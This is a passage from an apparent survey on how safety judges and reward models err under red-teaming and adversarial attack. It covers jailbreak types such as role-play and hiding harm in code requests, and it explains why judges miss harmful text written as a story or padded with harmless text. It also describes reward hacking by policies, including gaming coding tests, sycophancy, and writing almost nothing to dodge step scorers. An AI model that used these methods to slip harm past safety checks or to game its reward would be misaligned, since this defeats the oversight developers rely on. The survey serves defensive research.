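The first type is partial harmfulness, where the policy refuses but gives harmful information anyway, or gives it and then condemns it. The first-round policy declined to answer a question about murder weapons, but while explaining why, it described which weapons would suit which situations. In the second type, the attacker assigns the policy a role or places it in an imagined situation. In the third, the attacker asks for the advantages of something harmful. The second-round policy would say no if asked directly whether restricting access to education is good, but it sometimes explained the benefits when asked for them.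 In the fourth, the attacker hides the harm in instructions about form, such as a required opening phrase or a request for a computer program. The first-round policy wouldn't judge people by race when asked directly, but it could be led to write code that did.

Dai and colleagues attribute partial harmfulness to an intermediate stage of training, where the policy is becoming both more helpful and more harmless. They attribute the other three types to the policy's habit of following instructions. Both explanations are about the policy, and the paper doesn't give the cost model's scores for these responses. The four types are therefore a list of policy errors, and an unknown share of them are also errors of the cost model.

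Those errors are most likely to occur in partly harmful responses. A scorer that has learned to associate refusals with safety may give too much weight to the refusal and too little to the content that comes with it. In the WildGuard run described earlier, most of the additional harm that the scorer passed was of this kind. But the Safe RLHF cost model has also given unsafe scores to genuine refusals that contained alarming words, so it might flag a partial refusal for the wrong reason. The cost model's accuracy dropped in the round when red-team prompts were first added to the data, but the policy had also changed by then, so the attacks may not be the cause.

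Ganguli and colleagues come closer to directly comparing attackers' ratings with a model's scores. They trained a harmlessness model on the crowdworkers' choices between responses, which works like a cost model with the sign reversed, so a low score means harm. They scored every reply in each conversation and compared the lowest score with the attacker's own rating of success. On average, the lowest scores fell as the ratings rose, but they varied widely at every rating. They call the correlation "not perfect" and give no coefficient, so the result can't be converted into a false negative rate.

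Some of the spread comes from the people who rated the attacks. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the attacks again, their agreement with each other and the original attacker had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised it to 0.49. Some attacks also required expertise that the crowdworkers may not have had, such as the chemistry needed to judge whether instructions for making a drug would work.

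One disagreement in these results is harder to explain by noise alone. Ganguli and colleagues trained some policies by reinforcement learning to maximize the harmlessness model's score. Larger policies were clearly harder to attack by that score, but the attackers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. The larger policies may have become better at getting high scores without improving as much at resisting attacks, or the ratings may have been too rough to show a real improvement. The experiment wasn't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

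Another group of policies used rejection sampling. The policy wrote 16 responses, and the harmlessness model chose the two least harmful to show the attacker. These policies were the hardest to attack at any model size, often because their responses were evasive. When an attack did succeed, the harmlessness model had ranked the harmful response among the two least harmful. That ranking may still have been correct, because the other 14 responses may have been worse. Only a score with a fixed threshold, like a cost model's, could show whether the scoring was also at fault.

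### How attacks change the error rates of safety judges

The way a response is written can change a judge's verdict even when the harm stays the same. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 human-labeled responses, half of them harmful, which a language model rewrote in other styles. A human annotator relabeled the rewritten versions and agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. A second test put harmless answers before and after the unchanged harmful text. The table gives the share of harmful responses that four safety judges labeled safe.

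| Judge | Original | Rewritten as a story | Surrounded by harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% |

With only 50 harmful responses, each one changes the miss rate by two percentage points, so only the large differences mean much. WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original responses but missed every harmful one when it was surrounded by harmless text. The HarmBench classifier handled the surrounding text but missed three times as many harmful responses when they read like stories. Its false positive rate on stories also fell, from 22% to 14%, so it had become more likely to label any story safe, harmful or not. LLaMA Guard's false positive rate instead rose from 12% to 18%. Rewriting the responses as bullet points made almost no difference to any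 of the judges.

Eiras and colleagues edited these responses directly rather than obtaining them by attacking a policy. But role-play is one of the most common attacks, and a policy that accepts a role will often answer with a story. For a scorer with the HarmBench classifier's weakness, a successful role-play attack is probably more likely to be a joint failure than a successful plain request. The surrounded responses look much like the partial refusals in the Safe RLHF project.

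*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 264 harmful requests, first as written and then reworked with known attack techniques. The average share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack. The judge models that labeled the responses tended to mark safe ones as unsafe, so both percentages may be too high.

Maple and colleagues also ran a twelfth attack, which relied on framing and deception, but excluded it from the results because the evaluator couldn't handle it. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses when attacked than when not attacked, and errors by the judges are one of several possible explanations.

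*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the worst results. It tested four judges on 2,746 responses from attacks on four models. People had labeled half of the responses harmful, and the judges did little better than chance at telling which ones. On one model's responses, one judge scored a randomly chosen harmful response above a randomly chosen harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, where guessing would give 50%. Moving the threshold can't fix this, because the judge too often scores harmless responses above harmful ones.

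However, the sample makes the judges look worse than they would on a typical batch of attacks. Another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged every response in it as harmful, so the harmless half contains only responses that look harmful enough to be misclassified, and none of the plain refusals that make up most attack output. The results show that the four judges couldn't tell harmful responses from harmless ones in the hard cases, which are the cases a red-teamer most needs classified correctly.

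*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) traces many of the false positives to words such as "bomb" in historical or medical discussions, similar to the earlier lock-picking example. Giving a judge the context may not help much. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges and found that they could learn from new information but rarely changed their verdict when the context, or the developer's own definition of safety, conflicted with what they already treated as harmful.

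### When the scorer decides what counts as success

Automated attackers need a measure of success, and the cost model is a readily available one. But using it hides the errors that the developer most needs to find.

Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 prompts and 100 of the responses are truly harmful. The cost model catches 80 of these and misses 20. It also flags 90 of the 900 harmless responses. If the cost model decides what counts as a success, the attacker records 170 successes:

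| | Scored as harmful | Scored as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 80, recorded | 20, never recorded |
| Truly harmless | 90, recorded as successes | 810, never recorded |

The reported success rate is 17% when the true rate is 10%, and more than half of the recorded attacks are false positives. All 20 joint failures are missing from the record, as they would be at any error rates, because a joint failure is by definition a harmful response that the scorer passes. If the developer then trains the cost model on the recorded successes as new examples of harm, the training reinforces its 90 false positives without correcting the 20 failures it missed.

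Repeated attempts produce more false positives. If a judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless responses, an attacker that tries 10,000 variations of a prompt will get about 10 false successes on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of getting none would be about 1 in 22,000, so a method that counts a prompt as broken after one flagged response would report success on almost every prompt, even against a policy that never responds harmfully. Real errors aren't independent, because a judge tends to make the same mistake on similar responses, so some prompts would produce many false successes and others none.

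*Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of Best-of-N attacks, reports a similar case. One run produced 4 million responses from a small Qwen model, and the researchers labeled 500 of them by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts. Only 14% of the responses that one judge, Granite, had flagged as harmful were harmful, compared with 79% for the HarmBench classifier. On the 20 hardest prompts, people found harm in 2 of the 97 responses that only Granite had flagged, so nearly all of those apparent successes were mistakes by the judge. But Granite caught 85% of the harmful responses that at least one of the two judges flagged, while the HarmBench classifier caught only 30%.

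The labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* support the same conclusion. Of 6,642 attack responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, people judged 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so 22% of the flags were right. (The paper prints 78% next to the harmful count, but its counts give 22%.) In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives. In attacks that adjusted their prompts over many steps, people did not find later responses consistently more harmful than earlier ones.

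The correction multiplies the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. In the example above, precision is 80 out of 170, so the corrected rate is 8%. This is closer than 17% to the true rate of 10%, but it is still too low because the correction removes false positives without adding back the harm the judge missed.

Finding the harm that a judge missed requires reading responses it passed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labeled only flagged responses, which is reasonable because most of the others are obvious refusals and labels cost money, but it therefore can't estimate how much harm the StrongREJECT filter let through. *Escaping Alignment* includes a small check of 96 responses that both judges had passed, and 3 were harmful. Both judges passed about 3.8 million responses in total. If the 96 were a fair sample, roughly 120,000 harmful responses got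 past both judges, compared with about 29,000 that at least one of them caught. Three cases are far too few for a precise estimate, and the study counted partial or garbled harmful content as harmful. Still, when nearly every response passes, most of the harm can go undetected even if only a small share of the passed responses are harmful.

A second automated judge helps only where its mistakes differ from the scorer's. ARES can recognize a joint failure only because Liang and colleagues keep the judge separate from the reward model. They checked the judge against another company's model, which gave the same verdict at least 97% of the time, but they acknowledge that the system can't find harms the judge doesn't recognize. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than it looks, because judges can be nearly unanimous and wrong, as they sometimes were in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Three of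 that paper's judges were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time on responses that all the other judges got wrong.

The remaining option is for people to check the responses, or at least a sample of them. At the rate found in *Escaping Alignment*, a person would have to read about 32 responses that both judges had passed to find one that was harmful.

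## Adversaries trained against the scorer itself

Most red-teamers expose scoring errors only by accident, but an adversary trained against the scorer searches for them directly. The adversary can also attack the same scorer that a policy trains on, so researchers can compare the pressure each puts on it.

Bukharin and colleagues made that comparison with a method called Adv-RM. A policy trained well past its best point produced responses that the scorer misjudged on about 8% of prompts, while the adversary did so on nearly all of them. The two also produced very different text, yet retraining the scorer on the adversary's responses made it more robust in ordinary policy training. Their scorers rate general quality, as do most of the others in this section, so the results do not apply directly to harm.

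### How the adversary finds errors

Adv-RM uses two reward models: R₁, the target of the attack, and R₂, a second opinion. Bukharin and colleagues rescale both so that scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then use reinforcement learning to train a language model to

maximize E[R₁(x, y) − w·R₂(x, y)] subject to R₁(x, y) > T(x)

The threshold T(x) is the average score that R₁ gives to the starting model's responses to prompt x. The weight w is large (8, 10 and 12 in the experiments) because a plain gap between the scores doesn't show that a response is bad. A response with R₁ = 4 and R₂ = 1 has the same gap of 3 as one with R₁ = 1 and R₂ = −2, but both models score the first above average. With w = 10, the first earns −6 and the second earns 21. A response below the threshold always earns less than one above it, so the adversary can't succeed by writing text that both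 models score low.

A filter then removes failed attempts. It keeps a response in the attack data only if R₁ rates it above T(x) and its weighted gap is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting model's responses. If the starting model's gaps were normally distributed, about 2.5% of its responses would pass the gap test.

The filter keeps only extreme disagreement because mild disagreement carries little information. The weighted gap's correlation with true quality was only −0.05 among the starting model's ordinary responses, compared with −0.70 among the adversary's responses.

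### The adversary and an overoptimized policy

In a controlled test, Bukharin and colleagues treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth, in a setup like that of Gao and colleagues. They used its labels to train two 8-billion-parameter reward models that differed only in the order of their training data, and attacked one of them.

Under the standard criterion, an attack succeeds if the target scores the attacking response above another response and the large model scores it below. Two similar responses can meet this criterion by chance, so the strict criterion requires the target to score the attacking response above the starting model's average and the large model to score it at least 1.96 standard deviations below that average.

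The overoptimized policy trained for 150 steps, three times the number that gave the best results. TextFooler, an older attack, replaces words with synonyms. The table gives success rates on 128 prompts.

| Attack | Training prompts, standard | Training prompts, strict | Test prompts, standard | Test prompts, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overoptimized policy | 8.3% | 2.9% | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| TextFooler | 9.6% | 0% | 18.8% | 0% |
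| Adv-RM | 99.3% | 92.9% | 100% | 100% |

The overoptimized policy mostly wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Its training rewarded high scores from R₁, which good answers can get. The adversary loses reward whenever R₂ also scores the response highly, so good answers don't help it.

Removing one component of Adv-RM at a time supports this explanation. With equal weights on the two reward models, the strict success rate fell from 92.9% to 16.4%. It fell to zero without the threshold and to 73.3% without the filter. The heavy penalty for high scores from the second model therefore accounts for most of the adversary's advantage.

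The comparison isn't entirely even, because the adversary had four attempts at each prompt and Bukharin and colleagues kept the one with the largest weighted gap. A policy trained for longer than 150 steps might also have produced more bad responses. The success rate counts prompts rather than distinct errors, so an adversary that used one trick on every prompt would score 100%, while a policy that occasionally exploited ten different errors would score far lower.

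### Attacks on larger reward models

Bukharin and colleagues also used an adversary of 8 billion parameters to attack three much larger reward models. Four people compared 50 pairs of responses per method, without knowing which method had produced which response. Two language models judged attacks on 128 prompts.

| Target and attack | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B, overoptimized policy | 20% | 32% | 14% |
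| Skywork 27B, Adv-RM | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B, overoptimized policy | 24% | 7% | 3% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B, Adv-RM | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B, overoptimized policy | 18% | 23% | 19% |
| Nemotron 340B, Adv-RM | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The gap between the two pressures is smaller here than in the controlled test, but by the human count, Adv-RM still succeeded three to five times as often as the overoptimized policy.

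People confirmed 83% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B, but Llama 405B, acting as a judge, confirmed only 24%. Part of the difference may come from the counting rule, since a model's verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the two responses were swapped. Bukharin and colleagues also warn that the attacks may fool the judge as well as the target. The target is built on a Llama model, which might make shared weaknesses more likely, though they didn't test this. A developer who relied on Llama 405B alone would have thought the reward model much more robust than it was. Model judges can also overcount successful attacks. DeepSeek-R1 counted 56% of the TextFooler attacks on Skywork 27B as successes, while people counted 20%.

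Each reward model had its own weakness. Skywork gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to responses without punctuation.

Attacks on one reward model rarely worked on another. Bukharin and colleagues found weak transfer involving Skywork and none between the two Nemotron models. The design explains some of this, because the attack on Nemotron 340B rewarded the adversary for responses that a second model, Llama-Nemotron 70B, scored low. The attack on the 70B model used a different second model, so its failure to transfer to the 340B model is better evidence that the errors are particular to each scorer.

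### What disagreement between scorers misses

Adv-RM can't find an error that both reward models make, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what this costs. Suppose each scorer's error has a part c that all the scorers share and an independent part u of its own. For n scorers,

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/n

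expected disagreement = ((n − 1)/n)·Var(u)

Disagreement here means the average squared distance between each score and the mean score, so the shared part of the error doesn't affect it. With two scorers, Var(c) = 4 and Var(u) = 1 give the average score an error variance of 4.5 and a disagreement of 0.5. With Var(c) = 0 and Var(u) = 9, both are 4.5. The average score is equally unreliable in both cases, but disagreement is nine times higher in the case with no shared error.

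Even with better statistics, we can't tell from the scores alone whether a response is good or every scorer overrates it by the same amount. If we raise the true quality of a response by h and lower every scorer's error by h, all the scores stay the same. We need outside evidence to tell the two cases apart, such as human labels or an exact check of the answer.

The two scorers in the controlled test had the same training data and base model, so they probably shared many errors. Afrin and Shihab cite Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensembles help more when their members differ before reward training. They also cite Gleave and Irving, who used disagreement to choose training data for language reward models and did no better than random selection. That second result fits the correlation of −0.05 for ordinary responses.

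A policy can learn to exploit errors that several evaluators share, even without an adversary. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy was trained on math problems using the combined reward from several evaluators. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the combined reward kept rising, because the policy had settled on faulty reasoning templates that most of the evaluators rewarded.

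### Searches without a second scorer

An adversary needs a substitute for the truth, but that substitute doesn't have to be another scorer. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) use the identity of the model that wrote the text as the substitute. Their method, REFORM, is also more relevant to harm than Adv-RM, because they trained their reward models on two preference datasets that cover safety, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data and BeaverTails.

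REFORM builds a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To find good responses that score badly, it takes the five most likely next tokens from a well-aligned language model and picks the one that gives the text so far the lowest reward, with an extra term meant to keep the text fluent. To find bad responses that score well, it takes candidates from a model trained on reversed preferences and picks the one with the highest reward.

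A good response that a harm model scores badly is a false positive. Policy training and red-teaming tend not to reveal false positives, so a search that deliberately produces them is valuable. Random edits and rewrites by a prompted language model found many bad responses that scored well, but mostly failed to find good ones that scored badly. REFORM found both, though it covered the bad responses less completely.

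In one of its examples, a user asks for help with a cyberattack on a bank. The reward model scored a misspelled refusal at −1.2 and two answers that described attack methods at 2.1 and 3.3. Annotators had to choose between the two harmful answers, so the training data marked one of them, the higher-scoring one, as preferred. The reward model's mistake may therefore come partly from training data that rarely included a refusal in such comparisons.

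In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) train a language model solely on a reward model's scores for text that cannot be a good answer. The language model writes a response, a fixed mapping turns it into gibberish by replacing each token with another, and the reward model scores the gibberish.

The main target was a Skywork reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. It gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 17.5. With one mapping, the gibberish averaged 33.6 and beat the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt 97.6% of the time. With another, it averaged 43.8 and won all 800 comparisons. Random tokens averaged −3.4 and never won, so the reward model doesn't favor gibberish in general. The attack had to find particular patterns, some of which worked only in long responses. Under the first mapping, responses averaged over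 30 at the full 2,048 tokens but about 7 when cut to 1,792.

This attack maximizes the same quantity as ordinary policy training, the target's score, and succeeds nearly every time, so the objective alone can't explain the overoptimized policy's 8%. The mapping puts the search among texts that a normal language model would almost never write, and Zhang and colleagues turned off the KL penalty. Under the tilting formula, a policy that starts from fluent English would need an enormous gain in score to reach such text, and it would have to sample that text first. Ordinary policy training is therefore unlikely to exploit these errors, even though they are real.

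### What retraining on attacks repairs

Bukharin and colleagues turn each successful attack into a preference pair without human labels. They label the adversary's response as rejected and an ordinary response from the starting model, with an above-average score from R₁, as preferred. They add about 1,000 pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds the attack no longer succeeded, which shows only that this adversary could not find more errors.

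The new reward models were also more robust in policy training, although the attacks looked nothing like the overoptimized policy's output. With human preference data, policies kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. In the controlled test, the true score peaked only slightly higher, and the main benefit was a smaller decline afterward.

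About 1,000 attack examples gave the best policies, and adding more made the policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfits to the examples because they are too similar. Adv-RM also took three times as much GPU time as conventional training (672 hours versus 224), because each of its two rounds added 192 hours to train an adversary and 32 to retrain the reward model.

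In every pair, the preferred response comes from the starting model and the rejected one is unusual, so the reward model may learn to mark down any text unlike the starting model's. This could explain why pairs with gibberish and missing punctuation help against excessive formatting. The effect would be somewhat like an extra KL penalty.

Results from a different kind of attack fit this explanation. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained reward models to resist typos, token swaps and irrelevant inserted sentences, none of which a policy would normally produce. Policies trained against these hardened reward models moved less from their starting point than policies trained against unhardened ones. A language model judge preferred the first group's responses in about 46% of comparisons and the second group's in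 39% to 43%, with the rest tied.

The protection was uneven, however. Training against one attack, which uses the scorer's gradients to choose token swaps, cut that attack's success rate from 95% to 68%. The success rate of another attack, which picks words that fit the context, fell only from 99% to 97%. Even combining several kinds of training left the second attack's success rate at 97%.

If retraining mainly penalizes unusual text, it should do less to fix errors on ordinary-looking responses. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, tested Adv-RM on two such errors, sycophancy and gaming of coding tests. Sycophancy here means that a policy abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. A policy can game coding tests by, for example, writing the expected outputs into the program. The table shows how often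 policies based on Llama-3.1-8B did each.

| Training | Sycophancy | Gaming of coding tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 40.6% |
| Reward model retrained with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on Beigi and colleagues' attacks | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Beigi and colleagues' full method | 36.4% | 18.4% |

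Adv-RM removed about 60% of the sycophancy that training had added and about 39% of the gaming, which was only slightly better than averaging several reward models. Beigi and colleagues attribute what remained to biases that both of Adv-RM's reward models learned from the same data.

Their method replaces the second opinion with a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates whether a response is exploiting it. The classifier reduces the reward for suspicious responses throughout policy training. Retraining on their attacks without the classifier helped less, and they describe this as a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around. They were promoting a rival to Adv-RM, so the exact margins warrant some caution, but the partial repair is expected given the limits of disagreement.

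REFORM needs less new data for retraining. Pathmanathan and Huang produced variants for only the 5% of training pairs on which the reward model had the lowest loss, which added about 10% to the data. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. On average, the retrained models lost less accuracy when the test responses contained padding, misspellings or repeated harmful words, though not when harmful words were in capitals.

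Pathmanathan and Huang had to retrain the model from scratch, because training the existing one further on only the new pairs dropped its accuracy to 51.5%, close to guessing. A language model judge rated policies trained against the repaired models slightly less harmful. But Pathmanathan and Huang stopped their reinforcement learning early, so the experiment doesn't show whether the repair delays overoptimization.

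A reward model that resists attack may still be exploited by a policy trained against it. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested reward models that score each step of a math solution. They searched for up to 100 tokens that, when added to a flawed solution, would raise its score. For one small Skywork model, the tokens raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95. For a Qwen model, the score fell instead, from 0.66 to 0.44.

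Even so, policies learned to exploit the Qwen model by writing very little, which left few steps to mark as wrong. Across the experiments, policies reached rewards above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4% of the problems. The high reward is the important result, because a policy with only 1.5 billion parameters was expected to do poorly on these hard competition problems.

The mismatch probably arose because the attacker could only add text. The Qwen score for a solution is the score of its worst step. Extra tokens couldn't remove a bad step, but a policy could avoid writing one, which resembles blanket refusal under a safety scorer.

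### From quality to harm

None of these studies attacked a cost model with a fixed threshold at zero. The equivalent of Adv-RM for two cost models, C₁ and C₂, would be to

maximize E[w·C₂(x, y) − C₁(x, y)] subject to C₁(x, y) < 0

The adversary would look for responses that the target scores as safe but the other cost model scores as very harmful. The threshold at zero would replace T(x).

Many of the errors above, however, would not be errors in a cost model. Gibberish and responses that merely repeat a harmless prompt are safe, so a cost model is right to score them that way. A cost model's false negatives must contain real harm, so an adversary might find far fewer of them than these success rates suggest. To find errors that policies exploit, the adversary would also have to keep its responses helpful.

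Adv-RM's benefits might not extend to safety either. On the safety part of RewardBench, an earlier version of the reward model test, the retrained model scored 85.1%, compared with 85.4% for the conventional one. Its overall score was slightly higher, at 84.0% compared with 83.3%. The benchmark measures ordinary comparisons, not resistance to attack, so the result shows only that training on low-quality text didn't improve the model's general judgment of safety.

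Shared errors may be a bigger problem when scoring harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that safety judges sometimes agree with each other and are wrong. An adversary rewarded for disagreement between two cost models would avoid those cases. For example, it would get little reward for a partial refusal that both models score wrongly in the same way.

Automatic labeling is probably the hardest part of Adv-RM to transfer to harm cost models. Adv-RM labels an ordinary response from the starting model as better than a strange one from the adversary, which is usually correct for quality. But on a harmful prompt, the ordinary response may be dangerous and the strange one harmless nonsense. Labeling such a pair by Adv-RM's rule would teach the cost model the opposite of what it needs to learn. A developer would need people to label both responses, which would remove the saving in human labor that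 makes the method attractive.

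## What relabeling policy samples repairs

People can label the policy's own responses so that the cost model can learn from its mistakes on the text that training produces. This relabeling works best on harm that the cost model misses and the policy has already learned to exploit. It does much less for false positives, errors the policy hasn't reached, and harm that the labelers overlook.

### The relabeling loop

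Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set out the procedure as an algorithm for reward models. For a cost model, round k would go as follows, where π₀ is the policy before any reinforcement learning:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the latest policy, π_{k−1}.
2. Ask people to label each response safe or harmful and to rank the responses by harmlessness.
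3. Combine the new labels with those from earlier rounds, or set the old ones aside.
4. Train a new cost model on this data, starting from the same checkpoint every round.
5. Use the new cost model alone, or merge it with earlier ones.
6. Choose a starting policy, such as π₀ or π_{k−1}.
7. Optimize that policy against the cost model to get π_k, and return to step 1.

The loop works because policy training makes exploited errors common. In the earlier example with three possible responses, the disguised harmful answer makes up 1% of the starting policy's responses, so people labeling 100 of them would see it about once. After training at β = 0.25, they would see it about 48 times. If their labels teach the new cost model to predict the true cost of 3 instead of −1, and the developer restarts training from the original policy with the same settings, the total share of harmful responses falls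 from 48% to about four in a million.

The same 100 labels would almost certainly miss the false positive in the nurse example, because the trained policy so rarely gives the misjudged answer.

Collecting more labels on the old policy's responses isn't a good substitute. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that after the first policy update, the standard method's estimate of the reward model's parameters is no longer consistent, meaning it may not approach the right values even with unlimited data. A reward model that can't fit every response equally well will fit the common ones best, and training the policy changes which responses are common. The paper corrects for this shift using only the existing data, which saves labeling work, but no such correction can supply labels for kinds of responses that the data doesn't contain.

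### The first use in language models

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used an early version of this loop at Anthropic to try to fix reward models that became unreliable at high scores. To measure the problem, they split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against one of the two. The two models' scores agreed about the policy's progress for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model the policy was optimized against gave higher scores than the other.

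Bai and colleagues blamed the training data, which included few high-quality labeled responses. An optimized policy would supply more. For about five weeks, they deployed new policies to crowdworkers roughly once a week, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. They deployed several versions at once because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied.

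A controlled test also compared two policies whose reward models learned from about the same amount of data. One reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of the original model's responses. The other learned from about 15,000 comparisons from each of three sources: the original model, rejection sampling, and policies trained by reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model learned from the mixture. Fresh samples therefore helped even without more data, although the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the trained policies' samples and how much from rejection sampling.

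This evidence covers only helpfulness. The weekly update data contained 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no red-teaming data, and the controlled test used only helpfulness data.

Harmlessness may have needed new data more than helpfulness did. Earlier in the project, a policy's harmlessness scores reached the upper tail of the scores in the training data, while its helpfulness scores were still in the normal range. Many policies from that period recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

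More red-teaming data of the same kind would probably not have fixed this. Crowdworkers doing the red-teaming chose the more harmful response at each turn, so the conversations got steadily worse and rarely included a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. Bai and colleagues recommended that others ask crowdworkers to choose the better response instead. A relabeling loop for harm has the same problem, since a cost model learns little from labels on bad responses about which safe responses are good.

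### Four rounds with a known true score

Wolf and colleagues ran the most systematic test of the loop. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 million or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human labelers and supplied the true score. In each round, it compared two responses to each of 1,000 instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. The policy then trained for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001), and the researchers tested it on 2,000 other instructions.

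They ran four rounds of each method, with eight random seeds for all but one configuration, which had four. They varied three parts of the loop:

| Choice | Options tested |
|---|---|
| Preference data | The latest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all data from all rounds |
| Reward model | The latest one; the average or the lowest of all the models' scores; one model with averaged parameters |
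| Starting policy | The original; the latest; a blend of the previous starting policy and the latest |

Pooling all the data gave the best true scores, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. By the fourth round, however, the pooled reward models had four times as much training data as the others. Training on a fixed-size sample from all rounds did only slightly better than training on the latest round alone, so most of the advantage probably came from the amount of data rather than from mixing old and new data.

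The runs that used only the latest data are the better evidence for relabeling itself, because their fourth reward model was trained on no more comparisons than their first. The true score still stayed positive at KL divergences above 200, where first-round policies had collapsed to negative scores. These runs used only four seeds, but the result agrees with Bai and colleagues' controlled test.

Merging reward models made little difference at the smaller size, but with 160 million parameters, using the average or lowest score improved results considerably and came close to pooling the data by the fourth round. Both methods require running every earlier reward model during policy training, so each round takes more compute than the last.

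Restarting from the original policy was the most robust option, and runs that did so improved every round. Comparable runs that continued from the latest policy overoptimized again in the second round, and their average true score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Blended policies improved steadily on average, but the seeds that had overoptimized badly did not recover.

Wolf and colleagues attribute part of the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's responses. The three-response example shows how this can block recovery even if relabeling corrects the cost model perfectly. At β = 0.1, only 0.3% of the policy's responses are refusals after the first round. If training continues from there with eight samples per prompt, only about 2% of those groups of eight will contain a refusal. In the other groups, every response is equally harmful and gets the same bad score, so training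 has no better response to reinforce.

Restarting has a drawback too, since the policy must relearn everything useful from earlier rounds and can move only as far as one round of training allows. For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds. Some overoptimization remained after four rounds under every combination of choices.

### Why the gap reopens at high KL divergence

The average learned score and the average true score came closer together with each round. But averages can hide disagreement about the highest-scoring responses, which influence policy training most, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distributions of scores. They rescaled each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then computed the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two distributions differ.

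The discrepancy fell at first, as the policy's responses became more like those in the reward model's training data. It then rose at high KL divergence in every round, most rapidly in the first. The fourth reward model, for example, was trained on responses from the original policy and the first three trained policies. The fourth policy eventually produced responses unlike these, just as the first policy had produced responses unlike those used to train the first reward model.

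A policy can also reach unfamiliar text without moving further than its predecessor, because KL divergence measures distance but not direction. If relabeling corrects one shortcut, the next policy can move just as far toward a different one.

This can happen if the three-response example includes a second disguised answer with the same reward and predicted cost as the first but a starting probability of only 0.0001. After training at β = 0.1, the first disguised answer makes up about 99% of responses and the second about 1%. People who label 100 samples have a 37% chance of never seeing the second. If they miss it and the new cost model corrects only the first, restarting the policy at the same β gives the second answer a 79% share.

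The round of relabeling still helps, because it removes the nearest error and the next one takes more optimization to reach. Before the correction, disguised harm overtakes refusals once β falls below about 0.24, and afterward only once β falls below about 0.11. A policy that always gives the second answer also has a KL divergence of 9.2 from its starting point, compared with 4.6 for the first. The example is pessimistic in one respect, because a real cost model might generalize the correction from the first disguised answer to the second.

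Wolf and colleagues' experiment leaves several questions about harm open. The instructions came from the same source in every round, so the reward models were never trained on labeled responses to other kinds of prompts. Nobody attacked the policy between rounds or added attack prompts to the pool. The labels rated general quality, and the experiment had no safety limit or multiplier.

The labels were also correct by definition, because one model supplied both the labels and the true scores. Human labelers can miss disguised harm, and the new labels then repeat the cost model's mistake.

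### When retraining doesn't correct the error

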